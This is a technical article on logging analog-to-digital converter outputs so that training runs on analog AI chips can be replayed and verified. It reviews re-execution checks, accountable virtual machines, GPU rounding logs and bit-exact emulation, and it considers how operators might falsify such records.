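# Recording analog-to-digital converter outputs so that training on analog chips can be replayed digitally

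## Why can a training run on an analog chip not be repeated exactly?

An analog AI chip multiplies matrices by letting electric currents, charges or beams of light add up to the answer, whereas a digital processor computes each product with logic gates. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC, or simply converter) then measures the analog result and turns it into a whole-number code that ordinary digital circuits can process. Analog multiplication can save a good deal of energy because the matrix's numbers stay where the multiplication happens. But physical noise also enters the result, so the same multiplication done twice on the same chip can give two slightly different codes.

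Users of a trained network seldom notice the noise, since neural networks tolerate small errors. It is a problem, though, for anyone who later wants to verify how a model was trained. The simplest check is to run the computation again and compare results, but this is much less useful if an honest rerun also gives a different answer. One possible remedy is to record every code that the converters produce during training. All later processing of these codes is digital arithmetic, so another computer can repeat it bit for bit from the record.

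### Checking a run by running it again

Governments may one day set rules for training large models, for instance on the total computation or the content of the data. A company or rival state would then have to show that it had followed them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this. The operator runs the training and makes claims about it, and the verifier checks those claims without trusting the operator. At random moments, each chip's firmware saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory and a short fingerprint of that copy. The operator keeps a transcript of the run, which contains its settings (including the random seed), the training data in order, and a series of snapshots (saved copies of the training state). The verifier then has to check whether the training described in the transcript produces the weights that the chip held.

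Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run itself. Shavit therefore borrows the proof-of-learning procedure of Jia and colleagues, in which the verifier repeats only a few segments. A segment is the stretch between two snapshots W_i and W_{i+k} that lie k training steps apart. Starting from W_i, the verifier repeats the k steps with the declared data, arrives at weights W′_{i+k}, and accepts if

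‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε.

Such a check is generally called re-execution, and ε is the tolerance, the largest difference that the verifier attributes to noise. It has to be above zero for an honest operator to pass because, as Shavit notes, even two repetitions of the same updates gradually diverge. A dishonest operator can exploit this tolerance, and other researchers have already published attacks that fool the original procedure.

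Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still includes re-execution in its proposal. In one of its six layers of verification, physically secured chips check that declared workloads are reproducible, while sensors such as power meters help to check that the declared workloads add up to the data centre's total. The paper lists tests against code and data built to fool partial re-execution among its unsolved problems.

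### A training step on an analog core

A neural network consists of layers, each with a matrix W of adjustable numbers called weights. A training step begins with the forward pass. The first layer takes an input vector x, computes y = Wx, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same. A loss function measures the difference between the network's final output and the desired one as a single number. The backward pass then computes how much each layer contributed to the loss. It starts with an error vector δ at the output and multiplies it by the transposed matrix Wᵀ to obtain the error for the layer below. Averaging the products of errors and inputs over the B examples in a batch gives the weight gradient, G = (1/B) Σ δ_b x_bᵀ, which an optimizer uses to make a small change to W. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

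Some of this can be done digitally. In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) compute the forward and backward products on the analog core, the part of the chip that physically multiplies a vector by a matrix, and compute G and the optimizer's update digitally. They do this because the contributions to G nearly cancel. If one example contributes +10.0 and another −9.9, the useful remainder is 0.1, and rounding errors in the two large terms can exceed it.

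Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, describe how an IBM core with 512 rows and 512 columns computes a product. Each crossing of a row and a column has a pair of phase-change memory cells, which store values as electrical conductance. The difference between the two conductances represents one signed weight. Each of the 512 input numbers becomes a voltage pulse of fixed height whose length, up to 127 nanoseconds, represents the number's size. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals voltage times conductance, which performs the multiplication. The currents of a column then add up in a common wire, by Kirchhoff's law. In the converter at the foot of the column, the summed current charges small capacitors in alternation while a counter registers how often one fills, with separate counters for positive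 and negative currents. The converter's output code is the difference between the two counts, after a small correction for gain and offset.

The last capacitor usually retains some charge that is too small to complete a count. The code therefore determines the signal only to within about one converter step, the difference in signal between neighbouring codes.

Wu and colleagues write the whole path as one equation:

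y = s · C · ADC( (Ŵ − Ŵ₀) · DAC(x/C) + ξ )

DAC converts the digital input to analog, and ADC converts the analog output to digital. Ŵ is the conductances in the array, and Ŵ₀ is a reference array that makes negative weights possible. C scales the input to fit the conversion range, s translates conductances back into weights, and ξ is circuit noise. A verifier who has x, C and s can recompute the input to the array and everything after the output conversion, but knows the conductances only approximately and doesn't know ξ.

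Noise is more likely to change a code when the ideal voltage is close to one of the converter's thresholds. Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, model the noise as a random Gaussian amount added to the ideal voltage just before conversion. This model suits most cores with SRAM cells, the ordinary on-chip memory, but cores with other memory types may need more complicated models. The converter compares the sum with evenly spaced thresholds. Small noise rarely changes the code if the ideal voltage is midway between two thresholds, but two reads disagree half the time if it is exactly at one.

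That model can be used to estimate how often two reads of the same signal give different codes. If the signals are spread evenly over a converter step and the noise is small, the probability is about 1.13σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in steps. At a tenth of a step, about 58 of the 512 codes in a product would change from one read to the next. At a thousandth of a step, more than 40% of products would still contain at least one changed code. Actual noise is probably much larger than either value. In Luquin and colleagues' simulations, read noise causes an error of roughly 2.5% of the typical spread of the results. On a 9-bit converter whose range covers eight standard deviations of the signal, that is about one and a half steps.

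### What differs between two runs

For a verifier, the size of an analog error matters less than whether the error repeats. Luquin and colleagues treat the read noise of the memory cells and the noise of the converter as random. The largest circuit error in their core, however, is deterministic for a given matrix and input. It occurs because wires have resistance, so the voltage drops along a column by an amount that depends in a complicated way on the positions of the active inputs and the conductances there.

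The stored weights also make a run hard to repeat, because conductances drift after writing and are retained less well at high temperature. Memory cells of the same design also differ from each other. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues, 2026) reports that resistance typically varies by 5 to 30%, both between devices and between write cycles of one device. *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 1,189 phase-change cells and 1,268 memristors (cells whose resistance depends on the voltages applied earlier). Identical write pulses produced steps of random size, which also depended on the state of the cell.

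| Source of variation | Second run on the same chip | Run on another chip |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal noise in the circuits | New at every read | New at every read |
| Read noise of the memory cells | New at every read | New at every read |
| Random error in writing a weight | New at every write | New at every write |
| Drift of stored weights | Depends on the time since writing | Depends on the time and on the cells |
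| Temperature | Differs unless both runs heat up alike | Differs |
| Voltage drop along wires | Same, if inputs and conductances are the same | Differs somewhat |
| Differences between cells and between converters | Largely the same | Differs |

The chip's owner can measure the repeatable entries and correct for them. They help a verifier only if the verifier has access to the original chip in something close to its original state, and even then the sources of variation in the first three rows remain. Thermal noise cannot be regenerated from a seed the way a digital program's random numbers can.

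### Why a GPU is easier to repeat

Two training runs on GPUs, the digital processors on which most AI models train, also tend to diverge. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces differences of this sort to rounding, so Shavit's description of the cause as hardware-level noise is slightly misleading. Because floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 0.1 if the subtraction comes first. Ten thousand random orderings of a list of eight numbers produced 102 different sums.

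The order of operations can change if parallel cores add to a shared total as each one finishes (an atomic add), or if a different batch size leads the software to split the work differently. Fixing the order removes the differences between runs. In a test by Thinking Machines, a GPU multiplied the same pair of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices a thousand times, and all the results agreed to the last bit. Training is a little harder to repeat exactly than running a finished model, because a common way of computing the backward pass of attention (a central operation in language models) relies on atomic adds. One widely used alternative avoids them but needs 40% more arithmetic for that step. A verifier with a different type of GPU must also reproduce the original's rounding, which can be done in software. An analog core cannot be made repeatable by fixing the order of operations, because it has no such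 order.

### From one code to a different set of weights

Suppose two runs are identical until one converter in an early layer outputs 118 in the first run and 119 in the second. One entry of y is then one step larger in the second run. Each output of the next layer is a weighted sum of all its inputs, so the difference spreads to nearly every entry of that layer's output, and then to the network's output and the error vector δ. The backward pass carries the changed error back through all layers. Since each entry of G is a sum of products of an error and an input, nearly every weight receives a slightly different update.

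Digital rounding removes the smallest of these differences, and a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero can remove a change entirely. But a tiny change in an input can also push a column's signal across a converter threshold and change the output by a full step. In the update path of Wu and colleagues, a digital buffer collects small weight changes and sends a programming pulse to the array only once they add up to the smallest change the device can make. A tiny difference in the gradient can therefore shift that pulse to a different training step.

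From the second step on, the two runs compute with different weights, so they would keep diverging even if all noise stopped. Wu and colleagues rely on the same feedback to tolerate moderate writing errors, because later gradients are computed from the weights actually stored and can compensate for those errors. The two final models may well be equally good, but their weights will differ, and a verifier who compares them has to decide how much of the difference is due to noise.

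### What analog hardware has trained so far

As of October 2026, analog training is still small-scale and done mostly in simulation. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes training as harder than inference (using a finished model) because weight updates and the optimizer make it more sensitive to numerical error and device drift. The survey also treats broad applicability as an open problem.

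Wu and colleagues have gone furthest with general-purpose analog cores, though only on a simulator. They trained five language models from scratch, using a device model based on measurements of electrochemical memory cells. The models had 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters, while most earlier studies stopped at a few million. GPT-3, a digital model, had 175 billion, about 1,400 times as many as their largest. An earlier mixed-precision recipe failed at every size they compared. Their own recipe reached a validation loss of 4.87 on a medium-sized model, against 4.55 for digital training. The loss fell with model size N as N^−0.231, close to the digital N^−0.238, but remained higher than the digital loss throughout. The main experiments used one random seed each, and the simulated 9-bit output converters and 16-bit input converters could be expensive in a real chip.

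Other groups change the learning rule to suit the devices. Dupuis and colleagues used their measured device data to simulate networks in which each layer learns from its own signal, without a backward pass. On images of house numbers, this reached 84.9% accuracy with the more erratic memristors, while ordinary backpropagation remained at 31.5%. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) acknowledges that its method has also not yet been tested on real hardware. According to the review *Beyond Silicon* (2026), learning has run on physical resistive memory only in small arrays, while inference has run at larger scale. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment with 165,000 phase-change synapses.

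The largest models trained with analog hardware used optics, but only for one operation. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes training a Transformer with 1.07 billion parameters and a simpler network with 1.3 billion. Laser light carrying the error vector passed through a scattering medium, which multiplied the vector by a fixed random matrix, and a camera recorded the result. The rest of the computation was digital. Training the Transformer took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for conventional training in the same configuration. The camera is the analog-to-digital converter in this setup, so a record of its readings would capture everything analog in the run. A verifier with a second optical unit could not simply repeat the projection, because the random matrix is a property of the individual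 piece of scattering material.

Fully photonic networks are far smaller. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) reports 94.49% accuracy on handwritten digits with 1,796 tunable parameters, using a simulator of a chip that has not been built yet. Researchers are also working on physical chips. *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper on backpropagation in an integrated photonic network.

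No frontier model depends on analog training today, so developing a way to verify analog training would mean preparing for hardware that may not arrive.

### Recording instead of repeating

In a design like that of Wu and colleagues, the results of the physical process reach the digital side only through the converters. The converter record is the ordered list of all codes the converters produce during a run. A verifier who has this record, a snapshot and the training data can recompute the digital work of the segment after the snapshot exactly, taking a code from the record wherever the original run read one from an analog core. This is called replay, which means re-executing a computation with recorded values in place of the nondeterministic ones. The digital results should then match to the last bit, so that part of the check needs no tolerance. It does not cover the conductances in the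 array, and replay alone does not establish that the recorded codes are genuine.

Cryptographic hashes take away most of an operator's freedom to edit the record after learning what the verifier wants to see. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically of 256 bits. The same data always give the same string, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Publishing a hash early therefore commits the operator to the data without revealing them. If outsiders could guess the data and check their guesses against the hash, the operator mixes in a secret random number before hashing. Shavit's chips commit to weight snapshots this way.

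In a hash chain, the hash for step t covers the new codes r_t and the previous hash, h_t = H(h_{t−1}, r_t), so the latest hash fixes the entire record and its order. To check an old entry against the latest hash, the verifier has to recompute the chain from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree avoids this. The operator splits the record into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a block belongs to the root, the operator shows the block and one neighbouring hash for each level. For 1,048,576 blocks, that means 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

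No published system appears to record converter codes to verify analog training, but this is uncertain because a proposal could exist in a patent or under another name. The individual techniques are familiar. Shavit's design for digital chips includes snapshots, hashes and the re-execution of sampled segments, and programmers have long recorded a program's unpredictable inputs so that they can run it again exactly.

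## How has recording made other nondeterministic computations replayable?

Programmers have used such recordings mostly to find bugs. A crash that depends on exactly when a key is pressed may not happen again when the programmer restarts the program, but it will if the computer has recorded the keystroke and its timing and replays them. Researchers later adapted the technique to check computers that belong to someone else, and a version for neural network training on GPUs appeared in 2024. None of these systems contains an analog core, but much of their design also applies to analog chips.

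### The principle

Let s_t be the complete state of a computation after step t, and u_t the input that the verifier already knows, such as the program's data files. Let c_t be the chance value, meaning anything that enters during the step and that the verifier could not work out from the rest. The next state is then

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, u_t, c_t).

If F is deterministic, a verifier who has s_0, the known inputs and all the chance values can compute s_1, then s_2 from s_1, and so on, and every state will match the original to the last bit. The chance values can have any distribution and may even depend on the state, as the output of an analog core depends on the stored weights. Nobody has to store intermediate results, because the replay recomputes them.

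Backgammon players use this principle when they write down a game. The rules are F, and the list of moves and dice rolls is enough to reconstruct every position.

Replay goes wrong if F is not quite deterministic, if a chance value is missing from the list, or if a value enters at the wrong point. The last problem is the hardest to avoid on an ordinary computer, because a device such as a network card can interrupt the processor at any moment, and the replay has to repeat the interruption at the same instruction. A clock is too imprecise to identify that instruction because instructions take varying amounts of time. The recorder instead stores the position in the program and the number of branches the processor has taken so far.

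In 2002, security researchers used such a log to replay the execution of an entire operating system during a break-in. The system ran in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. The attack relied on a race between two operations that might have ended differently on another attempt, but the researchers could stop the replay at any point in the attack and see what the intruder had changed.

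In an analog training step, the state is the weights and the optimizer's memory, the known input is the batch of training data, and the chance values are the converter codes.

### A log that the operator cannot rewrite

The owner of a hacked computer has no reason to falsify the log, but an operator under inspection may have one. Such an operator could record false values that replay without error, or show different logs to different verifiers. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) proposed a design that prevents operators from showing different logs and prevents much of the falsification. The operator runs the agreed software in a virtual machine, and the program managing it, called the monitor, logs all messages and chance values. The operator's machine counts as correct if the verifier's trusted copy of the software, starting in the same state and receiving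 the same network messages, can send the same messages in return.

The log is a hash chain like the one described above for converter codes, with a few more fields. If entry i has type t_i (such as "sent" or "received") and content x_i, its hash is

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ i ‖ t_i ‖ H(x_i)), with h_0 = 0,

where ‖ joins strings end to end. With every message, the machine also sends the current i and h_i, signed with its private key. This signed pair is called an authenticator, and the recipients keep it. If the operator later changes an old entry, the chain no longer fits the authenticators that other people hold. The same happens if the operator keeps two versions of the log. Senders sign their messages too, so the operator cannot invent incoming ones, and both sides acknowledge receipt, so a dropped message leaves a trace.

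From time to time the monitor takes a snapshot. To save space, it stores only what has changed since the previous one, but it also computes a Merkle tree over the whole state and writes the root into the log. An audit of one segment then works as follows:

1. The verifier requests the log of the segment and checks the hash chain against the authenticators. If the operator refuses, the most recent authenticator proves that all entries up to its number must exist.
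2. The verifier downloads the snapshot from the start of the segment and checks it against the root in the log.
3. A quick syntactic check covers the format of the entries, the signatures and acknowledgements, and whether the logged messages agree with the data that entered the software.
4. The verifier replays the segment on the trusted copy and compares every output, as well as the hash of every later snapshot, with the log. Any difference at all counts as a fault.

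Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees for this procedure, on the usual assumptions about hashes and signatures. Completeness means that a full audit of a faulty machine will report a fault and produce evidence that a third party can check. Accuracy means that no audit of a correct machine will report a fault, and no valid evidence against it can exist. The verifier doesn't need to trust the monitor. If the operator tampers with the log, it will not match the authenticators. Otherwise, the verifier has the true sequence of messages. No correct execution produces the messages of a faulty machine, so replaying a faulty machine's log must fail, whatever else the monitor recorded.

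A verifier who replays only some of the segments still gets accurate results for those, but may miss a fault in a segment that nobody checks. In a training run, undeclared data in a single unchecked segment would alter the weights, and every later segment would still replay correctly from the altered snapshot.

### Catching cheats in Counterstrike

Haeberlen and colleagues tested their system on Counterstrike, an online shooting game for which players have written many cheats. They downloaded 26 cheats from discussion forums and concluded that an audit would catch every one, because each had to run inside the virtual machine and a replay on a clean copy of the game would therefore diverge from the recording. They reached this conclusion mostly by examining the cheats. They played with only four of them, and each time the audits exposed the cheater and cleared the honest players.

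At least four of the 26 cheats would be detectable however a programmer implemented them. For example, if a player fires more shots than the gun holds, no correct execution of the game can produce the same messages. A cheater might be able to avoid detection with the other cheats by rebuilding them outside the virtual machine.

An hour of play produced a log of about 480 MB, or 148 MB after compression. The frame rate fell by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames per second, mostly because of the recording rather than the hashes and signatures. Replaying a 37-minute log took 33 minutes, so a full audit takes about as much computing time as the original run.

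With the standard limit on its frame rate, Counterstrike waits for the next frame by reading the clock over and over. Each reading is a chance value that has to be recorded, so the log grew 18 times as fast until the monitor was modified to delay repeated readings. The size of a log depends on how often a program takes in chance values rather than on how much it computes. An analog training run takes in thousands of them with every matrix multiplication, so its record will be far larger than a game's.

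The guarantees have a gap that matters more for analog training than for games. An audit accepts any behaviour that some sequence of inputs could cause in the trusted copy, and it cannot verify inputs that don't arrive over the network. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of an aimbot, a program that points the player's weapon at opponents. If the aimbot runs on the operator's computer but outside the virtual machine, and sends false mouse movements to the USB port, the replay will reproduce a legal game by an extremely good player.

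One proposal is for keyboards and mice to sign their signals so that a verifier could tell real ones from invented ones. That would stop the false USB signals, but not a robot arm that types while a camera watches the screen, because the arm presses real keys. Converter codes are also local inputs, and an accountable virtual machine connected to an analog core would accept whatever codes the operator logged.

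### Rounding logs for GPU training

In GPU training, the unwanted differences between runs come from the arithmetic. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) considers a client who pays an operator to train a model and later asks a verifier to repeat the run. With a fixed random seed and deterministic software, the run is repeatable on one type of GPU, but another type may round differently, and the weights of the two runs then diverge.

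The match must be exact because the two parties settle disputes by comparing hashes of their weights, and hashes can't be compared within a tolerance. Each party hashes its weights at regular intervals and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the two roots agree, the audit is over. Otherwise the parties descend the trees to the first snapshot at which their hashes differ, and a judge needs to repeat only the training between that snapshot and the one before.

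To get the exact match, the operator trains with 64-bit numbers (FP64) and rounds the output of every layer to 32-bit precision (FP32), in both the forward and the backward pass. An FP64 number has 52 binary digits after the leading one, and an FP32 number has 23. The differences between GPUs usually affect only the last few of the 52 digits, so rounding removes them unless a value lies almost halfway between two FP32 numbers. In that case one GPU may round down and the other up, so the operator records the direction of rounding, and the verifier, who has computed nearly the same value, rounds it the same way.

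The verifier must not follow it everywhere, though. The table shows why, with rounding to whole numbers instead of FP32.

| Operator's value | Verifier's value | Each rounds to | If the verifier follows "down" | What the operator logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4999 | 7.5001 | 7 and 8 | 7, which is correct | "Down" |
| 7.0001 | 6.9999 | 7 and 7 | 6, which is wrong | "Ignore" |

The operator logs a direction only if the value is further than a threshold τ from the number to which it rounds. Let ε be the distance between neighbouring FP32 numbers and d the largest difference between the results of two GPUs. The rule is then safe if

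d < τ < ε/2 − d.

The lower limit prevents the mistake in the second row, and the upper limit ensures that every near-tie gets a direction. In the paper's tests, suitable thresholds ranged from 0.305ε for convolutions, which add up many products, to 0.499ε for normalization layers, whose results hardly differ between GPUs.

Each entry in the log has one of three values (down, ignore or up). Five entries have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, so they fit in one byte, at 1.6 bits per entry. One training step produced 105 MB of log for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and 22 MB for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Zip compression reduced these only slightly, to 96 and 20 MB. At 105 MB per step, the log for the full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would take up about 8 terabytes, compared with less than 100 MB for the model's weights.

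With the method, the verifier's weights were identical to the operator's in both tasks for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. Rounding without the log did not prevent the runs from diverging. A training step took the operator 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as a step without rounding and disk writes, and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. These figures may understate the slowdown, because Srivastava and colleagues do not state the precision of the baseline. If it was already FP64, the comparison leaves out the slowdown from switching to FP64 from a faster format.

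The verifier needed very little of the log. It corrected about 25 values per step for ResNet-50, out of roughly 456 million entries, and about 21 for GPT-2, out of roughly 92 million. The operator has to log the rest because nobody can tell in advance which values will differ on another GPU. When values were rounded more coarsely, by five more binary digits, the verifier needed no corrections on the two tasks tested, but this does not guarantee that other tasks would need none.

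The authors found a source of randomness that had been overlooked in PyTorch, the software library used for the tests. Its function for generating random numbers from a seed gave different numbers on different GPUs, even with the same seed, once a request exceeded a certain length. On the oldest GPU they checked, this happened at 40,961 numbers. They avoided the problem by generating long lists in shorter pieces. A designer of an analog recorder could easily overlook something similar, since the digital part of an analog chip also has random-number generators and parallel units.

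A dishonest operator might try to steer training by manipulating the rounding decisions in the log. With n near-ties, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of decisions, and the operator could look for one that gives the model some desired property. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a weak attack because all the resulting models still come from the declared data and settings. They also found that the final weights differed about 120 times as much between runs with different data orders as between runs on different GPUs. This supports their view but doesn't settle the question, since n would be around two million for the whole ResNet-50 run, and they call for more research.

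The published correction rule also does not check whether the verifier's own value is close to halfway, so an operator could log "down" for 7.8 and the verifier would round it to 7. Such a false entry shifts a value by at most one FP32 step, about a ten-millionth of its size. The verifier could prevent this by rejecting corrections to values that are not near-ties.

### Emulation instead of a log

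A rounding log no longer looks like the best solution for GPUs. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the log's inventors, does without one. It uses an ordinary processor to reproduce the exact rounding of NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply small matrices. NVIDIA does not fully document how these circuits add, so the researchers worked it out by running specially chosen numbers through them.

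One test uses large numbers that cancel each other, along with some very small ones. If the circuit adds a small number to a large one before the large ones have cancelled, the small one is lost because the circuit keeps too few digits to hold both. Trying all possible groups showed which products the circuit adds together. The Ampere generation of GPUs adds the first eight of sixteen products to the running total and then adds the other eight. The later Hopper generation adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more binary digit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to nearest.

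A simulator built on these rules matched the hardware to the last bit in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. It is slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds on a desktop-class processor to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which a data-centre GPU does in less than a millisecond. Badash and colleagues argue that a verifier can tolerate this because repeating the computation once is enough. That is plausible for a few sampled multiplications but not for a complete training run. The simulator also covers only NVIDIA hardware, does not include convolutions or attention, and has not yet been run as part of a whole model.

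*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes an emulator that imitates every rounding decision in a forward pass through Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers. The emulator has to imitate more than matrix multiplication. For the exponential function, Cankaya had a GPU compute the result for every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4 GB table. He also had to find out which of many multiplication routines NVIDIA's software selects for each matrix size. He could see no pattern in the selections, so he catalogued them.

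Cankaya compared the emulator with four types of GPU. On an A100 with 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate values in the attention part of a layer. It also matched the other main part of a layer on all four types, and a full pass through the model on an A100. Its known failure is on short texts on the H100, where, with 100 tokens, NVIDIA's software switched to a proprietary routine that the emulator does not model, and 37.9% of the values in one matrix product were wrong.

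If the software avoids atomic adds, the verifier needs little information besides the inputs: the GPU type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator split the model among GPUs, and the batch size of each forward pass. Only the batch size changes during operation, and it is a single whole number, far smaller than a rounding log of 22 or 105 MB a step.

Cankaya tested only inference, but training also needs the backward pass, which uses atomic adds. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *OpGuard* that deterministic replacements for these adds work at scale. They compare large training runs at ByteDance bit for bit, including the backward pass. They fix the random seeds, the data order, the choice of GPU routines and the order in which GPUs add up their results, and they log no chance values. If two runs still differ, they treat the difference as a sign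 of a bug, which has helped engineers diagnose 20 problems in production.

OpGuard is a debugging tool, and its simple checksums would not stop an operator who wanted to deceive a verifier. In a separate monitoring mode, it detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption, in which hardware computes a wrong result without reporting an error. These errors happen by chance and nobody records them, so an honest operator whose GPU made one would fail an exact replay of that segment. The accuracy guarantee of Haeberlen and colleagues therefore holds only as long as the hardware works correctly.

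### Why a converter record is not a rounding log

Digital training is moving away from recording chance values, because a GPU's rounding follows fixed rules that a verifier can apply once they have been discovered. Analog training cannot avoid recording in this way, because thermal noise follows no such rules.

A verifier relies more heavily on a converter record than on a rounding log, although both record how a finely graded quantity became a whole number. With a rounding log, the verifier has independently computed a value close to a rounding boundary, say 118.5001, and needs the log only to learn that the operator rounded it down. With an analog core, the verifier has at best an estimate and has to take the number 118 itself from the record, and the replay would run just as smoothly if the record contained 18 instead.

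Recording converter codes leaves more room for fraud than recording rounding directions. A false rounding entry changes a value by about a ten-millionth of its size, while a false code from a 9-bit converter, like those Wu and colleagues simulated, can be any of 512 numbers. In this respect, a converter code is more like a mouse movement in Counterstrike than a rounding direction.

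## Which values must be recorded in one analog training step?

Converter codes are the main random values in an analog training step, but a replay may need others too. The fewest values need recording when ordinary digital memory holds the weights and the chip loads them into the analog core for each multiplication, because the verifier then knows the exact weights at every point of the replay. If analog devices store the weights, the verifier no longer knows them exactly.

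*Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024) describes a typical core of this kind, in which the chip writes the weights into SRAM cells inside the core before it multiplies. *Mirage* (Demirkiran, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a training accelerator that multiplies with light. The accelerator, which is a design rather than a finished chip, keeps its weights in digital memory as 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32).

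### One step, value by value

A layer's weight matrix is usually larger than the core, so Mirage cuts it into tiles and multiplies one tile at a time. Digital circuits first convert the FP32 weights and inputs to integers. Each group of values shares the exponent of its largest member, so the circuits shift the other values to match and cut off the extra digits. The verifier can repeat these operations to determine exactly which integers went into the core.

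The light source, modulators and detectors also add errors, but the output code already includes their effect, so these errors need no separate entries.

After the conversion, digital circuits rebuild floating-point numbers from the codes, add up the tile outputs and apply the nonlinear function. The result, called the activation, is the next layer's input. The verifier can compute the activations, the loss and the error vector at the network's output from the recorded codes. The backward pass then sends the error through the core, and every layer produces another set of codes that the verifier cannot compute.

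Whether the weight gradient needs recording depends on the design. Wu and colleagues calculate it digitally, so a verifier who has the forward and backward codes can calculate it too. Mirage calculates it on the analog core, so each layer has three analog products, one forward and two backward. A recorder built for Wu and colleagues' scheme would miss the weight gradient product.

The optimizer's update is digital in both designs. Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients for every weight. A snapshot has to contain these averages, but the verifier can recompute them between snapshots.

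| Quantity | Status for the verifier |
|---|---|
| Training data and their order, random seeds, settings | Known from the operator's transcript |
| Weights and optimizer state at the start of a segment | Known from the snapshot |
| Inputs to the digital-to-analog converters | Recomputable |
| Forward outputs of the core | Need recording |
| Activations, loss, error at the output | Recomputable |
| Backward outputs of the core | Need recording |
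| Weight gradient | Recomputable if digital, needs recording if the core computes it |
| New weights and optimizer state | Recomputable |
| Digital gain, offset and scale constants | Need recording whenever they change |
| Order of tiles, number of repeated reads | Known if fixed in advance, otherwise need recording |

### One code and two weights

A network with one layer and one output is enough to show the effect of one code. The weights are (0.5, 0.25) and the input is x = (1, 2), so the ideal output is 0.5 · 1 + 0.25 · 2 = 1.0. The converter step is 0.1. In the first run, noise raises the signal and the converter returns code 11, which stands for y = 1.1.

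The desired output is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − 2)². Its gradient with respect to the weights is (y − 2)x. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

w_new = w − 0.1 · (y − 2) · x.

When y = 1.1, the error is −0.9, so the first weight grows by 0.09 and the second by 0.18. The table compares this run with a second run, in which the converter happens to return 9, and with a noiseless recomputation.

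| | Code | Output | Error | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 11 | 1.1 | −0.9 | (0.59, 0.43) |
| Second run | 9 | 0.9 | −1.1 | (0.61, 0.47) |
| Computation without noise | none | 1.0 | −1.0 | (0.60, 0.45) |

Only a replay with code 11 reproduces the weights of the first run. The noiseless computation is closer to the ideal but gives different weights. If the same input is repeated in the next step, the ideal output with the first run's weights is 1.45, exactly halfway between codes 14 and 15, so even the slightest noise can determine which code the converter outputs. With the noiseless weights, the ideal output is 1.50, in the middle of the range for code 15.

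A verifier who has the weights from before and after this step would not need the code, since a change of 0.09 in the first weight implies an output of 1.1. This works only because there is a single reading between the two sets of weights. Real snapshots may be many steps apart, with millions of readings in each step, and the verifier could not separate their effects.

### Where to tap the converter

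Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, describe a chip that IBM has built and tested. It runs finished networks and stores their weights in phase-change cells, so it is no example of weights in digital memory. It is a good example of where the converters sit, though. Each of its 64 cores contains an array for a 256 × 256 matrix and 256 converters, one for each row of cells. A converter delivers two 12-bit whole numbers, a count for the positive current and another for the negative current. A 24-bit bus carries both to a digital unit in the same core, which processes them as follows:

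1. It converts the counts to 16-bit floating-point numbers.
2. Two multiply-and-add circuits remove the converter's gain and offset errors.
3. The unit scales the result and, if the network requires it, sets negative values to zero.
4. It can add an 8-bit number that arrives from a neighbouring core.
5. After another optional removal of negative values, it converts the result to an 8-bit whole number and sends it on.

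The bus is the natural place for a recorder because the codes there have left the analog part and no digital circuit has changed them yet. Recording the 8-bit result of the fifth stage instead would take a third of the space, and a replay of everything downstream would work just as well. But the verifier could not check any of the five stages, and an operator could alter the gain constants without affecting the replay.

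Later values also contain less information about the core. Once the digital unit has set negative results to zero, a slightly negative reading looks the same as a strongly negative one. Subtracting one count from the other also loses information. Counts of 2,010 and 2,000 give the same difference as counts of 10 and 0, although the currents, and probably the noise, are very different. Anyone who wants to compare the readings with a physical model of the core will need the raw counts.

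Raw codes sometimes take less space than the numbers digital circuits convert them to. A 9-bit code like those in Wu and colleagues' simulations would take 32 bits if it were recorded after conversion to FP32.

### Calibration

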